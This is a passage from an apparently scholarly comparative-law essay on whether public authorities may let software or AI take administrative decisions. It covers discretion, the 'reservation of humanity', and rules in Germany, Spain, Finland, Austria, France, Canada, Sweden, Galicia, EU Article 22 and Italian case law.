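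The argument from delay is strong against Gallone's principle, at least if the principle covers every automated decision. It is much weaker against Ponce Solé's rule, because he already accepts the full automation of most bound powers. A tax office that stops checking routine returns by hand frees staff for hardship requests. His rule makes people wait only if there are more of those requests than those staff can handle, and in that case its defenders should say how long a wait they would accept.

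### Prediction where the law leaves room

Huergo Lora also challenges the assumption that machines should exercise bound powers and people discretionary ones. Where the law dictates a single answer, a rule-based program can work it out and there is nothing to predict. AI in the narrower sense is useful where the authority has room to choose. An inspectorate that suspects illegal tourist letting in thousands of flats cannot visit them all, but a model can rank them by likelihood to help it choose. A statute that lets an authority act when there is a "risk" makes a prediction part of the legal test. Spanish procedure law accepts any lawful form of evidence, so he sees no obstacle to proving the risk with a statistical model.

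Huergo Lora's *Informe nacional de España*, a national report covering case law up to September 2025, classifies uses of software by whether an official still decides and whether the system applies preset rules or has some autonomy. He gives examples from Spanish practice for three of the four combinations, including programs that issue rulings on their own from preset rules. He describes the fourth, an autonomous system that decides without an official, as "not applied (for now)".

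He sees no urgency in filling that gap. A wrong prediction about a flat does little harm, because the inspector goes there and finds nothing, but an authority should not base a ruling on a model if the outcome could depend on the model's margin of error. He also thinks that models cannot make value judgements. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one Spanish region restricted bars and restaurants to reduce contagion, while another left them open because it judged the risk acceptable and the economic damage worse. A model could estimate the infections and the lost income, but someone still had to decide which mattered more. Huergo Lora calls this step necessarily human, for structural and not merely legal reasons, and adds that his analysis does not depend on a reservation of humanity. He therefore rejects much of the suspicion of AI that surrounds the reservation but reaches a similar result for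 final decisions.

The structural argument fits models that output a probability. A language model asked about the restaurants would instead return a reasoned preference, and would probably argue for the opposite one on request. In his congress paper, Huergo Lora compared such models to fairground attractions, impressive but too unreliable for professional use, though later models have made that judgment out of date. Even so, the law gave the choice to the regional government, and a model's preference is not the government's until somebody there adopts it. Huergo Lora similarly says that a power given to an office implies a person exercising it, unless a rule provides otherwise. This argument rests on authority, which a legislature can reassign, rather than on what machines can do.

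### Reasons as the test

Michele Francaviglia, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Genoa, would drop the distinction between bound and discretionary powers. In *L'intelligenza artificiale nell'attività amministrativa* (2024), he calls discretion a "false criterion" for deciding what an authority may delegate to AI. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a machine can relate to the world as a person does. Building such a machine is a remote goal, and he sees little use in it, since an artificial agent need not work like a human one.

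He argues instead that the law controls discretion to protect the link between each choice and the purpose for which parliament granted the power. Officials show that link by giving reasons, which a court can check. This does not require a human decider, so a statute may let a machine choose between lawful options if the statute guarantees reasons that are accessible, rational and comprehensible to the person affected.

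He accepts that the Italian constitution presupposes human officials, for example when it makes them personally liable or says that public employees serve only the nation. But he argues against Gallone that those articles do not require every means the administration uses to be human. He also notes that Italian courts already tolerate opaque human decisions. When an authority makes a complex technical assessment, judges have mostly checked only whether it is internally irrational or illogical, and he sees no reason why an automated assessment should face a stricter test.

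Italy's Council of State has gone some way towards rejecting a general reservation. In 2018 a regional court in Rome annulled automated transfers of schoolteachers and warned of an "Orwellian" surrender of the administration's functions. In December 2019 the Council of State upheld the annulment on other grounds, but saw no reason in principle to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions, at least where the discretion is technical. Francaviglia approves of this openness to algorithms but criticises both courts for hardly asking which statute had given the ministry the power to automate.

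His test would open more decisions to AI now than when he proposed it, because current language models can write such reasons. Those may not be the reasons behind the outcome, but this matters less on his view because he models his test on the review of human decisions, which does not examine the official's actual motives either.

He makes one exception, for choices of pure merit, made on grounds such as expediency or convenience. These stay with people, because the reasons lose their protective role and the decider's own outlook inevitably shows. The council's choice of playground site seems to be one of them, since both sites are lawful and neither serves the purpose of the power better. The decision about the child has to serve the child's welfare, so on a strict reading a machine could take it if it gave adequate reasons. The argument from dignity supports the opposite results, with a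 person deciding about the child and a machine allowed to choose the playground site.

In a footnote, however, Francaviglia also excludes AI where discretion and merit are mixed. Many real decisions mix the two. The department may prefer one foster family to another partly because it lives closer or costs less. If such considerations trigger the exclusion, Francaviglia would reserve almost as much to people as Ponce Solé does. Otherwise, he needs a test for telling merit from discretion, and he admits that the area of pure merit has been shrinking for some time as courts extend their review.

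### A right to a good machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American scholar Aziz Huq examined possible grounds for reserving decisions to people, including the interest in taking part in a procedure and receiving reasons, and the worry that a machine treats people as members of a group. He found that none justifies a general right to a human decision. Many of the complaints concern the design of particular systems, and a better design would answer them. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

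In statistics, a model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time. Huq's right requires more than this, but the idea works well where predictions can be checked against outcomes. If the tax office predicts which debtors will pay within a year, it can wait a year and count how many did. It can also check whether the predictions are worse for the self-employed than for people on a salary, and the plumber could demand that check. This may be worth more to him than a right to have the claim decided by a clerk whose predictions nobody has ever checked.

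The proposal is much harder to apply to the decision whether his situation is a "hardship", because that depends on what the word should cover, and no later event can show that the office was right. In the care case, developers can check only some of the predictions against outcomes. If the child stays at home, the department may learn whether she came to harm, but if it removes her, nobody finds out what would have happened at home. Outcomes also cannot show whether a given risk justifies breaking up a family. Huq's right could therefore replace a human decision where the law requires a forecast, but where it requires an evaluation, someone must first settle the standard for testing the machine.

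*Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, proposes relaxing the rule against fettering discretion once human intervention makes a service worse. The rule guards against the risk that machines will treat different cases alike, which the article contrasts with the risk that people will treat like cases differently. The article accepts that the change would move the law a small step from individual justice towards uniform treatment. Courts would pay less attention to whether an authority had surrendered its judgement and more to whether it had bought, audited and tested the system properly. People would still decide the principles for distributing benefits.

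This describes the loss honestly, but the loss falls on particular people. The plumber with the unusual case loses his individual hearing, and better results for the average applicant do not help him. Parliament may decide that the exchange is worthwhile, but a tax office cannot make that decision about a right parliament granted, even if it buys a good system. Language models make the choice between the two risks less stark, though a model that reads every letter may treat two similar plumbers differently because one writes better.

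### Design choices and rule-making in disguise

Eduardo Gamero Casado, another Spanish professor of administrative law, defends automated discretion without requiring any such exchange. He argues that, outside fields the law expressly closes to automation, nothing in legal doctrine prevents an authority from automating a discretionary power, because it can adapt to circumstances through how it designs and configures the system. The tax office could, for instance, define hardship as a 50 per cent fall in income and lower the figure to 30 per cent in a recession. On this view, it has exercised its discretion, though earlier and for many cases at once.

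The Council of State reasoned in a similar way in April 2019. Francaviglia reports that, under the judgment, the algorithm must leave no discretion when it is applied, since a computer has none, and must provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, however improbable. The judges also described the algorithmic rule as a general administrative rule with full legal force, despite its mathematical form.

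That description leads to the most damaging reply to Gamero Casado. An office that writes 50 per cent into the program decides many cases early, but it also makes a rule for everyone who will ever apply. Legal systems usually let only certain bodies make rules, and typically require them to publish a draft, take comments and accept challenges to the rule itself. An office that puts the figure in its software avoids all of this, and applicants may never learn that there was a figure. Spanish law makes this fairly easy. According to Huergo Lora, the head of a central government body can authorise automation by posting a resolution on the body's website, without having to publish it in the official gazette. Spanish scholars disagree about whether such algorithms are regulations and must go through the procedure for regulations.

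Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) presents the same precision as an advantage. The thousands of officials who run a national programme have many chances to drift from what the legislature wanted, while an algorithm optimises for the objective its designers set. Because that objective must be mathematically exact, he thinks automation could push legislatures to write clearer statutes. He and Lai also argue that it would easily satisfy the American doctrine under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates rule-making power. But if parliament wrote "hardship" and a contractor turned that into "50 per cent", the exact rule in the program is the contractor's. Current language models also don't need an exact objective. An office can tell one to cancel debts that cause hardship without defining the word any further than the statute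 does.

The rule-making objection is also limited, because it supports requiring a proper procedure but does not show that a person must decide each case. A tax office with the power to make regulations could publish its figure, consult taxpayers' associations and then automate. The objection also applies to offices without computers, where staff may follow an internal circular that fixes the same 50 per cent. Treating the program as a rule may even weaken the individual's protection. Francaviglia notes that acts laying down general rules are exempt from several of the guarantees that Italian law attaches to individual decisions, including the duty to give reasons. More procedure is not always better, either. Huergo Lora warns of the example of Spanish town planning, where accumulated formalities led to frequent annulments and to delays that made the plans useless.

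Where a statute calls for judgement in each case, only another statute, not a regulation, can replace that judgement with a formula. The Spanish Supreme Court annulled the government's medicine-price formula even though the government had put it in a decree.

It is harder to say what an authority should publish when it uses machine learning. A model fitted to ten thousand care files contains no written rules that a parents' association could comment on. Francaviglia doubts whether the idea of a legal rule fits systems that keep changing their own logic. An office that uses a language model could publish the model's instructions, but these would tell readers little about how the model treats a self-employed plumber with a flat. The office would also have to publish the model's answers to a large set of sample cases. This would be an unusual kind of consultation, since few offices have ever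 told the public how their officials would decide a hundred sample cases, but it might be more informative than a draft regulation full of open terms.

The demand for a statute brings some opponents close to Ponce Solé. Francaviglia wants parliament to name the power it is automating, the type of AI and the conditions for its use, leaving only organisational and technical details to regulations. If a statute merely tells the tax office to cancel debts that cause hardship, neither he nor Ponce Solé would let the office hand the whole decision to a machine, though Gamero Casado would see no doctrinal obstacle. If parliament wanted to allow full automation, Ponce Solé would require it to justify an exception to human decision-making. Francaviglia sees no exception to justify and would require parliament only to meet the conditions that the constitution sets for any grant of power.

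## National laws that limit which decisions may be fully automated

Ponce Solé and Francaviglia disagree about discretion, but both want parliament to settle what an office may automate. Several legislatures have done so, with different limits. In Germany, Catalonia and Finland, the limit depends mainly on how much judgement a decision requires. France's Constitutional Council added a test based on the kind of software, and the Canadian government uses one based on how heavily a decision affects the person. Swedish law permits automated decisions in general, and Austria's lower house voted in September 2026 to permit many of them. Galicia, a region in north-western Spain, wrote the reservation of humanity into a statute under that name in 2025. Inside the European Union, these rules apply alongside Article 22 of the data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated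 processing of personal data.

### Germany's test of discretion

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue an individual decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). According to Ludwigs and Velling, the rule dates from 1 January 2017 and came with a law that modernised tax assessment.

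An office that wants to automate bus pass decisions therefore needs permission first, even though the law leaves it no choice of outcome. Either a regulation or a statute passed by parliament can give this permission, because the term used in the Act covers both. If the office may choose between several lawful outcomes, as in the care case, an official has to decide.

It is less clear whether section 35a reserves the plumber's request for an official. German courts recognise a margin of appreciation only in limited fields, such as the marking of examinations and the appraisal of civil servants. Elsewhere they fully review an authority's reading of an open term. If a statute obliges the tax office to cancel a debt that causes "hardship", the office may therefore have no margin of appreciation, and section 35a would not reserve the request for an official. It would do so if the statute instead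 gave the office a choice, as German tax law does when it lets the office remit taxes on grounds of fairness. Ponce Solé's reservation covers the request whether or not the office has a choice.

The best-known use of full automation under this test is for the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue fee notices fully automatically, again only where the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

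Tax and social security law are more permissive. According to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024), offices in these two fields may fully automate a decision unless something about the case gives them reason to have an official handle it, and they decide for themselves whether to use this option. Neither field's provision mentions discretion. A taxpayer can supply such a reason in a dedicated field on the tax return, which takes the return out of the automatic process to that extent.

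General administrative procedure has a weaker safeguard of the same kind. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the parliament of a state in south-western Germany, copied section 35a and added a duty to consider facts that a person reports if they matter in the individual case and the automatic procedure would have missed them. That would help the driver with the injured passenger only if he wrote about the injury.

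Section 35a does not apply to assisted decisions. It also does not distinguish between kinds of software, so a machine-learning system could issue bound decisions if a legal provision permitted it. Because section 35a is an ordinary statute, the federal parliament can pass a special law that allows a discretionary power to be automated, much as Ponce Solé would allow. So far German legislators have shown little interest in abandoning the rule. Guckelberger reports that most of the states have adopted it. A bill to reform the federal Act, in the version recommended in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), changes the provisions on electronic communication but leaves section 35a unchanged.

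### Objective criteria in Catalonia and the Spanish Charter

Spanish national law defines automated acts and requires an authority to name the bodies responsible for programming and supervising the system, but it does not address discretion. Article 44.2 of Catalan Law 26/2010 addresses it indirectly by allowing automation only for acts that an authority can adopt through programming based on objective criteria and parameters.

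The bus pass easily meets this test. The choice of a foster family fails it as long as nobody can state the criteria in advance. The playground is less clear. The council could choose the site by a points score, so that the result followed from objective parameters, but choosing those parameters would itself involve discretion. Gamero Casado's defence of automated discretion fits this wording quite well, so the Catalan rule gives less protection than the German one to people who want an official to look at their case. Machine learning is also hard to classify, because a fitted model applies numerical parameters but no programmer chose the criteria behind them. The legislature of 2010 was probably not thinking of such models.

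Spain's Digital Rights Charter, which the government adopted in July 2021, comes closest to Ponce Solé's own rule. It gives people a right to have discretionary decisions reserved for humans, unless a rule provides for automated decisions with adequate safeguards. The Charter is not legally binding, so breaching it is not enough to get a decision annulled. Its exception is also wider than his, because he requires a statute, while the Charter would accept a lower-ranking rule.

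Another right in the Charter may work against the reservation. A person can demand an explanation when an authority departs from what an automated system proposed. This guards against arbitrary officials, but it also means that only officials who disagree with the system have the extra task of justifying their choice.

### Finland's rules on individual cases

In November 2019 a Finnish deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without an adequate basis in legislation. Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023. Under the chapter, an authority may let software decide a matter if the authority has assessed in advance that no part of the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do.

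Unlike the German test, the Finnish one can allow full automation in some cases under a single power but not in others. If the Finnish tax office had to cancel debts that cause hardship, it could let software grant the request of someone who plainly has nothing but a minimum pension, and send the plumber's letter to an official. The official might then assess only whether the illness counts, and leave the software to calculate the amount and issue the ruling.

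Finnish law also requires the outcome of an automated decision to follow from processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the applicable law. This rules out decisions by machine-learning systems, however well they perform, and in that respect Finland is stricter than Germany. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to demand a free review by a human being.

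The authority decides in advance which matters contain nothing to weigh, and much depends on that assessment. If the form has no space to report illness, the plumber's request looks like any other, and no official sees it until the plumber asks for a review.

### Austria's turn to automation

Austria long had the strictest rule for ordinary administrative procedure: a human had to approve every written ruling. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to change this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reported the next day that the three governing parties had voted for the new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act and the two opposition parties against it. The upper house still had to consent, which commentators regarded as a formality, and the new rules take effect at the end of the day on which the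 law is promulgated. A parliamentary press release, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026), adds that the same law provides for benefits without an application, modelled on the family allowance.

The Austrian government's explanatory notes (Österreichisches Parlament, *Erläuterungen*) differ from the German position. They state that some room for decision, whether from discretion or open legal terms, does not in itself rule out full automation. An authority can decide in advance, by ordinance or internal circular, how it will exercise its discretion, and programmers can build the resulting groups of cases into the software. Gamero Casado makes a similar argument, but here the reasoning supports an actual statute.

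The Austrian law instead requires the highest authority in a field to name by ordinance the matters that offices may automate. Where that authority has not acted, an office may name matters itself. A matter must be suitable for automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the art. According to the notes, the obvious candidates are mass procedures largely determined by statute. The public can learn from the ordinance that a kind of decision is automated, although the ordinance need not include the figures used in the program. Without an ordinance, an office could write such a figure into a program and the public might not know that the decision was automated.

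In committee, State Secretary Alexander Pröll said that only mass decisions, such as those on similar subsidy applications, would be considered for automation, and that the law was not meant for individual building permits. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a ministry representative also ruled out using AI to weigh evidence. The Green opposition objected in a press release, *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), that the law does not limit automation to simple mass procedures. They have a point, since a later government could interpret "suitable" more broadly without returning to parliament.

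The Greens also complained that the government had deleted a right, included in the first draft, to demand a human decision on an application. People can still object to an automated ruling within two weeks. An objection cancels the ruling, and an official must decide afresh. This is a strong safeguard for a review after the fact, because the person does not first have to convince anyone that the machine was wrong. But it does not help people who do not object, and the Greens compared the two weeks with the two months in which the authority may withdraw or change the ruling on its own initiative.

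Austrian law also distinguishes between kinds of system. The distinction goes back to 1980, when the Constitutional Court considered when a computer-produced ruling could count as the authority's own. The Court held that it could if the competent official approved the printed ruling, or if the authority approved the program and the program left the staff operating it nothing to decide. The explanatory notes apply the same idea to current software. An official can approve a rule-based program once, because its outcome for each input is fixed. For a machine-learning system, the authority also needs traceable training data and a documented test phase, and as a rule the system must not be able to develop its own way of reaching results. France had imposed a similar limit eight years earlier.

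### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

In Decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators had objected that an authority would give up its own assessment of people's situations, and that nobody could know the rules of a self-learning algorithm in advance. The Council reasoned that the authority still assesses the person's situation, using an algorithm and following rules and criteria it has defined beforehand.

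The Council pointed to several conditions. The authority must state on the decision that an algorithm produced it and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret. Anyone affected can appeal to the administration, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions also may not use sensitive data, so no French office could leave the plumber's request entirely to software that had to process his medical certificates.

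The best-known condition concerns learning systems. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

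The rule on self-revision does not ban machine learning. A model that developers train once and then fix does not revise its own rules, so it would pass, and this includes current language models. Even a model retrained every year would pass if the authority checked and approved each version. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle. An office could tell the plumber which model it used and what instructions it gave, but it could hardly explain in detail how the model had arrived at its view of his letter. If a court took that duty seriously, it would exclude many fixed models that the rule on self-revision allows.

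The Council did not rule out automating discretionary decisions, so a French office may automate a choice that German law would reserve for an official, provided that it has defined the criteria in advance. Ponce Solé's objection to deciding before hearing the person applies fully to such decisions. Other rules can still require human involvement. In April 2020 the Council considered the algorithms that universities use to help rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. It noted that a university cannot decide on an application solely by algorithm, because a committee has to assess the applicant's merits.

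### Canada's impact levels

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, takes no account of whether a power is discretionary. It binds most federal departments, as an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the administration, and has no force in the provinces. Before a department puts a system into service, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels:

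| Level | Typical effect of the decisions | Who may decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Likely to be reversible, short-term | The system alone |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human being, with set points for human intervention on the way |
| IV | Irreversible, perpetual | A human being, with set points for human intervention on the way |

A department could let software decide on the plumber's debt, since it can correct a wrong refusal later, while the removal of a child would belong at one of the two upper levels. This matches many people's sense of what is at stake better than the test of discretion does. It also protects people in some cases where the law dictates the outcome. If a statute requires an office to withdraw a residence permit from anyone who has been abroad for more than a year, the German test does not prevent automation,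 although the office may have confused two people with the same name. An official handling the file could notice the mistake even though she has no choice about the outcome.

Canada's federal immigration department has published an assessment of a model, rated level II, that sorts visitor visa applications. In routine cases the model can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically. Officers decide the remaining cases and check every applicant on security and criminal grounds, and only an officer can refuse a visa. Officers have to judge, among other things, whether the visitor will leave Canada at the end of the stay. Under the German test, the need for such a judgement would probably keep the whole decision with an official, whereas the Canadian department automates only favourable findings on eligibility.

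The weakness of the Canadian approach is its scoring. Departments assess their own systems with a questionnaire that gives points for precautions such as consulting outside experts or testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points may take 15 per cent off its risk score, which can bring a system down from level III to level II. Good precautions make errors less likely, but they do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse, and reversibility is one of the main criteria that separate the levels.

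### Sweden's general permission

Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official, by several officials together, or by automated means. Authorities do not need separate permission to automate decisions in the legislation for their field. The section makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion, use machine learning or have serious effects. In 2022 parliament also allowed the elected committees of municipalities to delegate decisions to automated systems.

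Under the general rules of procedure, a Swedish authority that automates decisions still normally has to let people comment on the material before it decides against them, and to give reasons for any decision that affects them more than slightly. If the software cannot do this properly, the authority has to involve an official, so these duties limit automation less as software improves. The legislature has in effect left each authority to judge which decisions to automate, subject to the data protection regulation and the courts.

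How well authorities use that freedom depends partly on supervision. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, individual income tax and learner's driving permits. It found that automation had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check and follow up the results. These are mostly routine decisions that German or Finnish law could also allow software to make, so the Swedish experience provides little evidence about automated discretion.

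### Galicia's reservation of humanity

Comunidad Autónoma de Galicia's *Ley 2/2025, de 2 de abril* (2025) is a law on AI that binds the regional administration and its public bodies. Galicia's parliament could draw on all these models except the Austrian one when it passed the law. Article 12, headed "reservation of humanity and of human review", combines several of the tests in six paragraphs.

It first allows the administration to use AI in its practical and technical work and in adopting formal acts, both procedural steps and final rulings, within the limits that follow.

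The second paragraph requires that, when AI supports a decision or provides its basis, the administration take the precautions needed to reduce any bias in the body that decides. The drafters seem to have had automation bias in mind, but they did not specify the precautions. The system's output does not count as an administrative act until the head of the competent body validates it.

The third paragraph allows fully automated acts only if they require neither a subjective assessment of the circumstances nor a legal interpretation. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *El despliegue de la inteligencia artificial en las comunidades autónomas*, reads this as limiting full automation to bound powers and reserving to people any act that depends on an open legal term. On that reading, the plumber's request is clearly reserved, which it may not be under section 35a. Taken literally, the exclusion of legal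 interpretation would reserve much more, since even the bus pass office may have to settle whether a student who spends the term in another city "lives" in the town. The sensible reading is that somebody may interpret the rule once, when writing the program, so that the individual act needs no interpretation.

The fourth paragraph contains the exception. An authority may automate even an act that calls for assessment or interpretation if it meets two sets of conditions:

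- The competent body must first approve instructions that define, in detail and without ambiguity, the ordinary cases to which the automation applies.
- The technical body must design a system that follows the law and those instructions, does not allow unsupervised changes to how it works, and gives simple information with which people can understand and question the result.

By restricting the exception to "ordinary cases", the Galician drafters seem to accept that an authority can structure most of its discretion in advance but not all of it. English law similarly lets an authority follow a policy if it remains open to exceptions. The tax office could define the usual forms of hardship and automate decisions on those. The plumber fits none of the definitions, so an official would have to consider his case. The article does not explain how the system should recognise that a case is not ordinary.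 If the system refused everyone who failed the conditions, it would be deciding the cases that the article leaves to people.

Tahirí Moreno thinks the conditions are so demanding that authorities will hardly ever automate discretionary acts. That seems right for machine learning, because few offices could give people enough information to question a large model's result. The conditions are less demanding for a rule-based program. They roughly require an office to write down the criteria, have engineers implement them and keep control of later changes, which a careful office would do anyway.

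Another problem is that the instructions turn a choice that a statute gave the authority into a fixed test, and the authority adopts them by administrative resolution, without following the procedure for regulations. The Supreme Court's ruling on medicine prices suggests that only a statute can allow this. Galicia's parliament has authorised the practice by statute, as Ponce Solé would want, but the statute is general and covers every kind of discretionary act the regional administration might automate.

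Under the fifth paragraph, the rules for each automated procedure must settle when, how and how far people intervene. A further test, similar to the Canadian one, concerns how serious the effects are. If an AI system's decisions, forecasts or recommendations have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical or mental integrity, a person must validate them during the process and a person must take the final decision. This rule would cover the removal of a child, however detailed the department's instructions were.

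The last paragraph gives people a right to submit complaints and suggestions about the systems, in addition to ordinary appeals. A separate article of the same law is more useful to someone facing an automated decision, since it lets them demand that a public employee be involved if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Tahirí Moreno would limit this right to unfavourable decisions, because extending it to all favourable ones could cancel much of the benefit of automation. That risk seems small, since people who are content with a decision have little reason to use the right.

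His main criticism is that the second and third paragraphs together let an authority get round the ban on fully automated discretionary acts. Such an act is unlawful unless the exception applies, but the same system may produce the same result if the head of the competent body validates it, which makes the decision semi-automated. Even for the gravest decisions, the law adds a final human decision but does not exclude AI. Tahirí Moreno concludes that article 12 establishes a principle of human supervision, validation or review, and that Galicia does not exclude AI entirely from any field, apart from the systems that EU law already prohibits.

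Whether the article matches its heading depends on how the reservation is defined. Tahirí Moreno applies Ponce Solé's well-known definition, but Ponce Solé also proposes a milder rule, which is met when an official uses AI to help decide a discretionary case. Under that rule, Galicia does have a reservation, with an exception that is probably too broad.

The criticism of validation is harder to answer, because the Galician law does not define what the head of the body has to do. As Tahirí Moreno reads it, another provision lets the authority base its reasons on the system's forecast or recommendation, so the person who validates the result may also adopt the machine's reasons. Under the notes to the Austrian law, which are more exact, a draft written by a machine remains an official's decision only if an official has examined its content comprehensively and then confirmed it. Otherwise it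 counts as fully automated. Under the Galician wording, the head of a department could approve two hundred drafts in a morning, and each would count as a human decision unless a court held that validating a draft includes reading the file.

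## Laws that require a human part in automated decisions

The German test and most of Galicia's article 12 sort decisions into those that a machine may take alone and those that it may not. Other rules let a machine take part in any decision, whether about a bus pass or a child, as long as a human being can still change the outcome. This position lies between Ponce Solé's reservation and Gamero Casado's defence of automated discretion, and prevails in EU law. Under it, an office does not have to settle whether "hardship" involves discretion, but it is hard to define what the human being must do. Some rules only let people ask for a human being afterwards, while others require an official to adopt every ruling.

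### The general rule in Article 22

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's data protection authorities treat this right as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

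Article 22 covers every kind of software, from the one-line bus pass program to a language model. The authorities' example of an automated decision is a fine based purely on evidence from a speed camera. But the regulation protects only the personal data of individuals, so Article 22 does not apply to the choice between two playground sites. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

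Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. The first two matter little to public authorities, because a tax office, for example, has no contract with taxpayers, and according to the regulation's preamble people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority asks them to. Authorities therefore depend on an authorising law, and the German, Finnish and Austrian provisions on automated decisions can all serve as one.

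The exceptions in Article 22 carry different safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on an authorising law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the legislature. The preamble mentions human intervention for all three exceptions, but it is not binding in the way an article is. Article 22 therefore sets no explicit minimum for the exception that matters most to public authorities. Finland has filled the gap with a free human review, and Austria with an objection that cancels the ruling. Sweden's general permission contains no safeguard of its own, so a Swedish authority has to rely on the ordinary rules of procedure, and it is debatable whether those are enough.

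Fully automated decisions need a stronger justification when they use health data or other sensitive data. A person at the office would have to read the plumber's medical certificates unless the plumber explicitly consented to software alone deciding on them, or a law serving a substantial public interest allowed it.

### More than a token gesture

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an office might try to escape it by having a clerk approve whatever the program proposes. In guidelines they revised in February 2018, the data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation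 should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the data protection risks.

This test helps with the Galician problem of the department head who approves two hundred drafts in a morning. She has the authority to change each one and presumably the competence, but she has not considered the data. Under the guidelines, those rulings remain fully automated despite her signature, and the administration would need to rely on one of the exceptions. A regional statute cannot lower this standard, because EU law takes precedence. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could accept a lower standard.

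The test covers the conditions under which the clerk works and does not require her ever to disagree with the program. An office could satisfy it with a clerk who has the power, the training and the whole file but follows the program every time. She may be right to do so if the program is good. There is a good deal of research on whether people in her position notice the program's mistakes.

### The teachers and the algorithm

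The Italian principle of non-exclusivity came out of disputes over the education ministry's use of an algorithm to assign teachers to posts after a 2015 reform. Della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, describes a simplified version of such a case. Teachers state their preferences for a level of education and a place, and the algorithm fills the posts in order of the teachers' ranking. Caio, a teacher who ranks very high, gets a school far from home that he did not choose, while teachers ranked below him get their first choice. The authority refuses to show him the source code. Caio goes to court to see it, objects that nobody published the criteria, and argues that a human should have checked the result, at least at the end.

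Real teachers and their unions made similar complaints. In March 2017 the regional court in Rome held that the output of such a program was an administrative act, that the authority was as responsible for it as for any other, and that a union could have access to the source code. The Council of State ruled on the assignments in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It approved of automation in principle, reasoning that good administration means reaching public goals with the least time and money. In a passage that Rossa quotes, it required courts to check the whole process, including how people built the program and what data they entered. The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts.

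In judgment 8472 of December 2019 and judgment 881 of February 2020, the Council of State set out three principles, drawing mainly on the data protection regulation. People must be able to know when an algorithm is used and understand how it works. The authority must prevent the algorithm from discriminating. Under the principle of non-exclusivity, the process must always include a human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated decision.

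The judges derived the principle from Article 22 of the GDPR, but their words "in any event" go further than the article because they leave no room for exceptions. The GDPR would let the Italian parliament authorise fully automated assignment of teachers, with suitable safeguards, but the judges' principle would still require a person. Parliament could probably override the principle by statute, since it comes from case law, unless the courts gave it constitutional rank, as Gallone wants.

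The judges were less clear about what the person must do. A human contribution "able to" refute the decision could come from an official who looks at a ruling only when someone complains. But judgment 881 also compares the principle to the model engineers call "human in the loop", in which, as the judges described it, the machine must interact with a human being to produce its result. On that description, a person would have to take part in every ruling. Rossa takes the strict view that an official "in flesh and blood" must adopt the final act and answer for it. He argues that to answer for it, the official must be able to reconstruct the steps by which the system reached its result, so non-exclusivity works only with transparency.

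Caio's case supports him on this point. An official who looked at Caio's assignment would see a teacher, a school and a distance, but could not tell whether the program had made a mistake without knowing how it had treated the thousands of other teachers. If she moved him to the school he wanted, she would have to move someone else. The published criteria would help Caio more than her signature, because he could use them to show that the program had broken its own ranking order. The outcomes of the 2019 cases also depended mostly on transparency and very little on non-exclusivity.

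According to Rossa, later judgments have taken the same approach, including one from the regional court in Naples in 2022 and the Council of State's judgment 4929 of 2025.

### From case law to statute

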